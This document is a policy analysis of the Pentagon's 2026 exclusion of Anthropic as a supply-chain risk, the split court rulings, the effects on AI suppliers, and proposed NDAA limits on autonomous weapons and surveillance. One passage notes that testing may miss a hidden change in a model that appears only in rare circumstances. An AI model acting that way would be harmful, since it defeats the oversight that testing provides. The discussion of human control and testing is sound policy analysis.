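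Two other laws let the government exclude a supplier for security reasons. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it worried about attacks on military networks through foreign-made technology. The law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage, maliciously alter or otherwise subvert a national security system, such as one used for intelligence or to command troops. The defense secretary must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must explain this to Congress. Just Security's first analysis of the dispute found no public record of the Pentagon using this law against any company. A later Just Security article reports one earlier case in which a company was publicly designated a supply-chain risk, a Swiss company with alleged Russian ties.

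The second law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, dates from 2018 and is broader. It applies to "any person", not only an adversary, who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" or disrupt its function. An agency must normally give a supplier notice and a chance to respond before excluding it, but can delay this when national security is urgently at stake. The supplier has 60 days to challenge the exclusion, and can do so only in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

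The government can go further by telling all its agencies to stop using a supplier's products, or by telling its contractors to stop dealing with the supplier. Suppose a software company has Anthropic as a subcontractor on a military command system, and also uses Claude in a help desk for the tax agency and a billing program for hospitals. Each measure would affect the company differently:

| Measure | Command system | Tax help desk | Hospital billing |
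|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon ends its own contract with Anthropic | Claude stays | Claude stays | Claude stays |
| § 3252 designation | Claude goes | Claude stays | Claude stays |
| § 4713 exclusion by the Pentagon | Claude goes | Claude stays | Claude stays |
| Ban on use by federal agencies | Claude goes | Claude goes | Claude stays |
| Ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Claude goes | Claude goes | Claude goes |

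The president can also use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make companies accept orders needed for national defense and fill them first. In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. He never did, so the dispute did not settle whether the Act could make a developer drop usage restrictions or retrain a model. Either would be a much less familiar use of the law than making a factory deliver its usual product sooner.

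### How the Anthropic dispute unfolded

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to add Claude to the GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, though the court's ruling does not list which ones.

Anthropic kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare and that the law had not caught up with mass surveillance. It also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

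From 4 December to 4 March, Amodei and the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft contract language. Michael later said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either prohibition. He described this as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Both descriptions are understandable, because exceptions would make the prohibitions more flexible, but a commander who needed one during an attack would have to wait for the company's answer.

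The Pentagon's other main objection arose from the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Media reports in the court record said Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation, according to Bot Mutiny. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor had raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before it imposed any penalty that the company did not object to its technology's use in the operation. The official record doesn't show whether the executive was asking about Claude's reliability, the legality of the operation or something else. A question is weak evidence that a company plans to interfere, but an officer relying on Claude in the next operation might reasonably want to know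 why the executive asked.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By the undisputed account of Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

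Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying the company could not "in good conscience" agree. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic.

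The formal justification came afterward, in a four-page memorandum on the risk that Michael wrote on 2 March, the next business day. The Pentagon's regulations required an assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael said that his own office had taken over such assessments for AI. He was therefore seeking a concession from Anthropic while also judging how dangerous the company was for withholding it. Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, relying on both laws. The next day, Michael was still trying to close a deal with Amodei.

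### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic filed in both courts on 9 March because only the D.C. Circuit could review the § 4713 exclusion. Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March and set them aside on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion in April and upheld it by 2–1 on 25 September.

| | California court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Measures reviewed | § 3252 designation, ban across agencies, ban on contractors' dealings | § 4713 exclusion |
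| Does the law on supply-chain risk cover Anthropic? | No, it is aimed at covert acts by an adversary | Yes, and motive is irrelevant |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was the notice adequate? | No, it should have come first | Yes, later notice was enough |
| Did the Pentagon have to try something milder? | It showed no sign of having considered this | It could choose "a clean break" |

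Both rulings can stand because they apply different laws to different measures. Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower § 3252. Unless a higher court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but those contractors can use Claude for other customers, and civilian agencies can buy it.

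The D.C. Circuit's reading of § 4713 depends on taking "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. On that reading, a developer that trains its model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating it to deny a function, even if it has good reasons. Anthropic answered that it could not switch off or alter a model it had already delivered. The majority replied that the company shapes every new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on models "trapped in amber".

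Lin had considered the same concern about new versions, noting that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each one and that the Pentagon decides when to install it. Testing should catch a model that openly refuses a task, but it is much less likely to catch a hidden change that appears only in rare circumstances. Any developer could make such a change, however, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. At the D.C. Circuit hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao also called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This opacity is a poor reason to exclude one developer and buy from its competitors, though it is a good reason for caution about military AI in general.

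The judges' accounts of the government's motive are harder to reconcile. The majority noted that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract in 2025 even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. In January 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only when Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms. The majority concluded that the refusal caused the exclusion, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

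Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much the same history. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restrictions for two years and called them a security risk only after newspapers reported the dispute. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Anthropic made its final refusal publicly, so the timing can't show whether the government was reacting to the refusal itself or to the public statement. The breadth of the measures is better evidence. A customer that has failed to agree on terms might well remove the product from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. It has no obvious reason to stop a contractor from using the product in hospital software, or to stop the housing finance regulator from using it at all. The government conceded that no law authorized Hegseth's ban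 on contractors' unrelated dealings. Lin's explanation therefore fits the wider bans well, while the majority's is more plausible for the narrower § 4713 exclusion.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented in the D.C. Circuit without addressing the free-speech question. She argued that "manipulate" in § 4713 covers only "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", because the words around it include "sabotage" and "maliciously". Congress, she wrote, meant the law to deal with "nefarious actors". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. At the hearing, Henderson had called the exclusion "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

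The dissent's reading seems to fit the law's purpose better. If "manipulate" covers any deliberate control over what a product does, Congress had little apparent reason to list sabotage and malicious functions separately. The majority's strongest textual point is that § 4713 uses "any person" where the older law uses "an adversary", which suggests that Congress wanted to reach more suppliers. But Congress could have meant to cover careless or corrupt American companies without covering honest ones that negotiate hard.

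On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the three-judge panel or before all its active judges. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that the Pentagon skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

The argument about notice may be stronger than it first appears. In August the same court had ruled that the Pentagon should have warned Hesai, a Chinese company, before labeling it a "Chinese military company". In Anthropic's case, the judges called any such error harmless because the Pentagon sent its evidence on 19 March, considered Anthropic's response and refused to reverse its decision on 3 June. But by then Hegseth had publicly called the decision final, and officials are less likely to reconsider a decision after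 doing so.

The case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because, in three major cases since 2018, the full court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive. The government has also appealed Lin's temporary March order, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

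### Was the Pentagon right?

A supplier should not be able to decide in the middle of a war which lawful operations its customer may carry out. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty such decisions create when the military depends on the product. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But commanders plan around the tools they have, and even a small chance that a tool will refuse a task can make it useless for work on which lives depend.

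The Pentagon also had a practical reason to do more than cancel its own contract with Anthropic. Much of its access to Claude came through other companies' products, which would still have contained the model after a cancellation. An exclusion that covers subcontractors solves this problem. Lin replied that ordinary debarment already restricts subcontracts, but the rule she cited exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include some versions of Claude.

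Still, the Pentagon could have used its contracts to bar contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work. Justice Department lawyers said in court that the § 3252 designation did not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general license to write software for a national security system, but that the Pentagon could forbid this separately, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, on the law firm Wiley's website.

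Anthropic's best argument is that it never tried to force its terms on the Pentagon. It stated and explained two restrictions in advance and offered to help the Pentagon stop using Claude. Hegseth suggested that the Pentagon was a hostage, but a buyer in that position can leave, though replacing Claude took about seven months. The Pentagon also benefits when a developer is candid about what its model cannot do safely. A developer that can expect a national security designation for insisting on such a limit has a reason not to disclose its doubts.

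Just Security distinguishes operational judgments, such as removing Claude from military systems, from legal sanctions that pressure others not to deal with Anthropic. It argues that judges should defer to the government much more on operational judgments. This distinction is sensible, and it implies that the Pentagon was entitled to replace Claude but had no good case for the wider bans. The § 4713 exclusion is the hardest to classify because it removes Claude only from the Pentagon's own supply chain, as a customer might, but also officially labels the company a security risk.

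### Effects on other suppliers

Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The warning follows from the majority's reasoning. OpenAI trains its models and runs safeguards that can block military requests, so on a broad reading it too can "deny" the Pentagon a function. The Pentagon's willingness to accept OpenAI's terms protects the company, but officials could withdraw that acceptance.

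The risk of a penalty can deter a firm from taking a contract, even if no one has threatened to impose one. Suppose a developer could earn $20 million in profit from a Pentagon contract but sees a 10 percent chance of a later deadlock over terms. If the Pentagon would respond only by ending the contract, the developer can still expect to gain. But if the response would cost the developer $500 million in profit from other customers, the expected penalty is $50 million, which is more than the contract would earn.

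The developer can avoid that penalty by staying out of the market, which leaves the Pentagon with fewer suppliers, or by entering and accepting whatever the Pentagon later asks. Staying out does not protect it completely, because a contractor may still build the developer's model into a military product. Firms with strong objections or large civilian businesses are more likely to stay out, so the remaining suppliers will tend to be more compliant.

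In their brief in the California case, the trade associations reported that their members feared similar treatment without prior "findings or process". Industry Trade Associations (2026) also supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. The members sell to the government and would like its powers over them to be limited, so their fears are predictable. But they also have reason to avoid annoying a major customer, and their associations criticized it in court anyway.

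There is better evidence that the penalties frightened Anthropic's customers. By late March, many defense contractors were looking for a way to drop Claude. After the D.C. Circuit ruled, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The exclusion does not require this, but a cautious contractor may still do it, because running one AI model for Pentagon work and another for everyone else costs money, and the contractor could lose a contract if it used the wrong one by mistake.

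OpenAI, Google and other AI developers made new deals with the Pentagon after it punished Anthropic, so the punishment has not visibly driven developers away. They may have concluded that they would never want to refuse what Anthropic refused, or that they could settle any disagreement quietly.

The evidence on whether Anthropic's punishment led other suppliers to accept weaker terms is mixed. Days after the government punished Anthropic, OpenAI asked for and obtained tighter wording on surveillance, so a supplier could still negotiate limits if it accepted the principle of lawful use. Google later accepted weaker terms, and its contract denies it any veto, which resembles Hegseth's complaint about Anthropic. Google may have accepted these terms because of what happened to Anthropic, or because it had already decided that military customers should set their own limits. No AI developer is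 publicly known to have changed its terms because of the case, but a company that gave way out of fear would have little reason to announce it. Drafts of Google's contract from before and after 27 February would be much better evidence than its public statements.

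## Setting limits by law, procurement standards or in-house capacity

Three days after OpenAI announced its agreement for classified networks, Sam Altman posted a new clause on surveillance. He admitted that the original deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Tillipman attributes the change to public backlash, including an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees, rather than to a formal legal review. She considers this a poor way to make rules for military surveillance.

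### Why contracts are a weak source of rules

A contract binds only the parties that sign it, so the limits vary by supplier. The Pentagon can promise not to track Americans with one developer's model and then do it with another's. Most of the terms are secret. OpenAI published extracts from its agreement but did not say whether it was an other transaction agreement, an ordinary contract or an agreement with another company that supplies the Pentagon. Tillipman points out that OpenAI's rights depend on the type of agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether the published limits are enforceable.

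The company and the government can renegotiate a contract's limits at any time, and under an ordinary contract the government can also order changes or cancel for its own convenience. The people the limits protect usually have no say. If an agency used OpenAI's model to track someone through purchased location data, that person might have a claim under the Constitution or surveillance law, which apply whatever the contract says. But they normally couldn't sue for breach of the Pentagon's contract with OpenAI.

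Tillipman expects contracts to matter more as the administration cuts standard clauses from the Federal Acquisition Regulation. GSA has also proposed an "any lawful" purpose rule for civilian agencies. Its draft clause would bar AI systems from refusing requests because of a contractor's "discretionary policies".

Contracts do have the advantage of speed. OpenAI's critics won better wording on surveillance in three days, which Congress could hardly have matched, though the parties to the contract could remove it just as quickly. OpenAI says its contract also keeps today's rules on autonomous weapons in place even if the law changes. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) concludes from Supreme Court precedent and a leading treatise on contract law that it probably doesn't.

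### A law that covers every supplier

The day before the Pentagon moved against Anthropic, ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic Pentagon Dispute* (2026) summarized Castro's argument for settling such questions in public. Castro wanted Congress to set the legal boundaries of military AI and the Pentagon to adopt a doctrine on human control, auditing and accountability.

A law forbidding a use would reduce what a supplier loses by refusing it. Suppose three equally good developers compete for a contract that would bring $90 million in profit, a tenth of it from analyzing bulk data on Americans. A developer that refuses that work while its rivals accept it gives up a one-in-three chance of the whole contract, or $30 million in expected profit. If a law forbids the work, the profit falls to $81 million and each developer still has a one-in-three chance of winning the contract.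 Each then loses only $3 million in expected profit, and none loses the contract to a rival willing to do the work.

If Congress prohibited a use, contracts that allow "any lawful use" would no longer permit it, and nobody would have to renegotiate them. A law can also cover models that reach the military inside another company's product. For example, a stand-alone Senate bill on GovInfo covers contracts for hosting and integrating a model as well as supplying one.

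Secrecy would still make violations hard to detect, but Congress can demand records and send investigators with security clearances, which a supplier can't do. A law also doesn't help a supplier that wants stricter limits than Congress chose. That supplier could still lose the sale, and under the D.C. Circuit's reading of § 4713 it could be excluded.

### The fiscal 2027 defense bills

Congress sets military policy each year in the National Defense Authorization Act. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version for fiscal year 2027 by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June (MeriTalk), and the full House had passed the bill by late July (Ioanes, 2026, *House-passed defense bill includes controversial US-Israel tech measure*). The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June. Senate Democrats blocked the bill on 14 July to protest the handling of the war with Iran (CBS News,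 *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*). As of mid-October, only the committee had approved the Senate version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). If the full Senate passes a bill, the two chambers must still agree on one text and send it to the president.

*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compares the versions section by section. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) and the Arms Control Association give more detail on autonomous weapons. The table shows the two texts as they stood in June and July.

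| | House | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Pentagon must update its policy within a year and preserve human command responsibility | Puts Directive 3000.09's review process into law; operators must be able to supervise and stop the system; AI may not decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon |
| Domestic surveillance | No AI provision in Field's comparison | Less specific protections than in other Democratic senators' bills |
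| Testing | Program to report and fix AI incidents; framework for deploying models rapidly | Testing criteria, including realistic conditions and adaptive enemies; record of failures and near misses |
| Supplier terms | Government purpose rights by default; Pentagon may ban and remove certain AI platforms | Competition for AI models; exclusive government rights to its data; no vendor lock-in; public reporting of other transaction agreements |

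The Senate version would restrain the Pentagon more, because the department can rewrite its own directive but not a law. It would also strengthen OpenAI's contract, which bars AI from controlling weapons independently only where existing rules require human control. It would require that operators be able to intervene and that the system record how it selected targets, so investigators could reconstruct a mistaken strike.

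Even so, the Senate version would not ban lethal autonomous weapons, and the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Senate version also doesn't address the waivers that Directive 3000.09 allows, so Basumallik and colleagues find it unclear whether those waivers would still be available. They suggest that detailed rules could expire after one or two years, so that Congress would have to revisit them before they became obsolete.

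The House version is vaguer on weapons but usefully broader in the kinds of AI it covers. It applies to AI that can "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, according to JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). That would include software that ranks targets for an officer to approve, which Directive 3000.09 may not cover. But the House leaves most of the new policy's content to the Pentagon. ARI's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, a statement from an advocacy group, criticizes the House for not strengthening the requirements for human control.

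Both versions are weakest on surveillance, where a law is most needed because officials can already argue that an "any lawful use" clause lets them compile profiles of Americans from purchased data. Democratic senators have proposed more specific limits in separate bills. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to put stronger protections in the final bill.

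The Senate's rules on weapons largely follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. They have a better chance of passing than most minority proposals because the committee's Republican majority accepted them into its base text, but the Arms Control Association calls their final passage uncertain.

### Tested safety as a condition of sale

A law can forbid certain uses of a model, but it can't make the model reliable in the uses that remain legal. Procurement standards can give suppliers a reason to work on reliability by barring the Pentagon from buying models that fail required tests. They also stop competing developers from skipping tests for fear that a rival will deliver first.

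ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that suppliers demonstrate privacy, robustness, human oversight, verification and explainability before the Pentagon awards a contract. Suppliers would record the results on a standard "model card", along with known ways the model fails, a description of its training data and the tasks it suits. ARI argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems, which operators can do little about once the military has fielded a system. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* similarly argues that procurement can influence how a supplier designs a weapon, whereas a legal review determines whether the military may use it.

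A model card's reliability depends on the supplier's honesty. Suppose admitting a weakness would cut a supplier's chance of earning $20 million by 20 percentage points, so that hiding it is worth $4 million. If auditors would catch one such omission in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $40 million to make hiding the weakness unprofitable. If the Pentagon ran more of the tests itself, it could catch more omissions and deter them with a smaller penalty.

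Standards also favor large firms, because much of the cost of certification doesn't depend on the size of the contract. A $1 million certification would take 2% of the profit of a developer that expected to make $50 million, but two-thirds of the profit of a start-up that expected $1.5 million. The Senate committee evidently sees this as a problem in cybersecurity, where many contractors already need certificates. The U.S. Senate's *S. 4784* (2026) would offer small firms and newcomers grants of up to $100,000 each toward assessments, with a total budget of $50 million, enough for 500 firms at the maximum grant. Similar grants for AI testing would cost little compared with losing a good supplier.

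The other danger is that a supplier or program office could satisfy a vague requirement with a well-written document, and the law for fiscal 2026 already gives some reason to worry about this. It orders the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, covering performance, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles. But Congress set no minimum level of performance, and Basumallik and colleagues point out that it left terms such as "governance structures" undefined.

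The timetable is also slow. The framework is due in June 2027 and the first assessments of major systems in January 2028, by which time developers will have replaced most of the models now in use. Only systems with at least 500 users a year count as major, but the number of users is a poor guide to how much harm a system can do. A targeting tool with 40 users could go without the compulsory assessment while a popular writing assistant got one. Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to ask how the Pentagon will assess the smaller systems.

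Congress has been loosening requirements as well as adding them. In 2025, Gledhill's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* warned that the year's defense bill would cut back both the disclosure of cost data and the testing of contractors' claims. The testing rules matter far more to safety than the disclosure rules.

### Expertise and data inside the government

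In their opinion article *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins blame decades of outsourcing for the government's loss of technical ability. If they are right, stricter contract terms would not fix the underlying weakness, because officials who don't understand a system must still rely on the company that sold it.

To recover some of that ability, the Pentagon would need people who can test models, connect them to military software and move the work to another supplier, but it wouldn't need to train its own rival to Claude or ChatGPT. If it hired 300 such people at $400,000 a year each, including equipment, they would cost $120 million a year, more than the average of $100 million a year that one of the 2025 agreements could have paid. The Pentagon could afford that, but hiring them would be hard when AI developers want the same people. It has instead made deep cuts to its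 testing office and has too few staff to oversee AI.

Congress can also create a body without giving it any capacity. The fiscal 2026 law ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials to plan for much more advanced AI, but gave it no dedicated staff or budget and required it to meet only once a quarter. Basumallik and colleagues report that, as of the end of June 2026, there was no public sign that the Pentagon had met the April deadline for setting it up, though the law doesn't require an announcement.

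Controlling data may be a cheaper way for the Pentagon to gain independence from suppliers. If it keeps its own test questions, corrected answers and records of past failures, it can use them to test a new model within days. The Senate version would require the government to own the data and bar suppliers from using it to train commercial models. This would protect secrets, but it would also weaken one reason for developers to enter the military market, which is to apply what they learn there to their civilian products.

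Rights to the supplier's own software are harder to settle. According to Field, the House version would grant government purpose rights by default in software under any contract, unless the supplier proves otherwise, while the Senate version limits them to noncommercial products. The Senate's approach suits AI models better, because some of the AI firms Bowne surveyed would refuse a contract that required such rights, and the government can switch between commercial models without owning any of them.

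The military may also want to own systems that it cannot risk having switched off. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes a provision that reserves a function for federal employees and the armed forces. It was apparently aimed at companies that hoped to own parts of the Golden Dome missile shield and license their use to the Pentagon. The bill still allowed surveillance and targeting tools, such as the Maven Smart System, to be sold by subscription.

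In-house capacity strengthens the government's position with its suppliers but does not limit what the government does with AI. A department that can run and modify its own models can use them for surveillance without a company's consent or safeguards. In-house capacity would do the most good alongside a law that restricts how the government uses AI.

### Whether existing law and command are enough

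Supporters of "any lawful use" can reply that the Constitution, surveillance law and the law of armed conflict already bind the military whichever model it uses, and that an officer who orders an unlawful attack is responsible for it with or without AI. Commanders also answer to elected leaders, unlike a developer's executives. New laws could be out of date within a year or two, or forbid something that later proves safer than the alternative. The House version is closer to this view because it preserves existing command responsibility and leaves the details to the Pentagon.

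This is a good argument against giving suppliers a veto, but a weaker one against new legislation. Congress writes the law and can amend it when technology changes what it permits. Command responsibility also works best when someone can trace harm to a decision. An officer who approves a target can answer for it, but it's harder to say who should answer when a model omits a report that would have shown civilians in the building and no one notices. The Senate's requirement to keep targeting records would make command responsibility more effective.

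Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the Lieber Institute discusses alongside procurement, obliges member states to review whether international law would prohibit a new weapon or method of warfare. The rule binds France, Germany and the United Kingdom. The United States never ratified the protocol and reviews weapons under its own policies, which the Pentagon can revise. A French supplier can therefore expect a legal review of a new AI weapon whatever its contract says. But governments need not publish these reviews, and a model that only summarizes intelligence may not count as a weapon or method of warfare.
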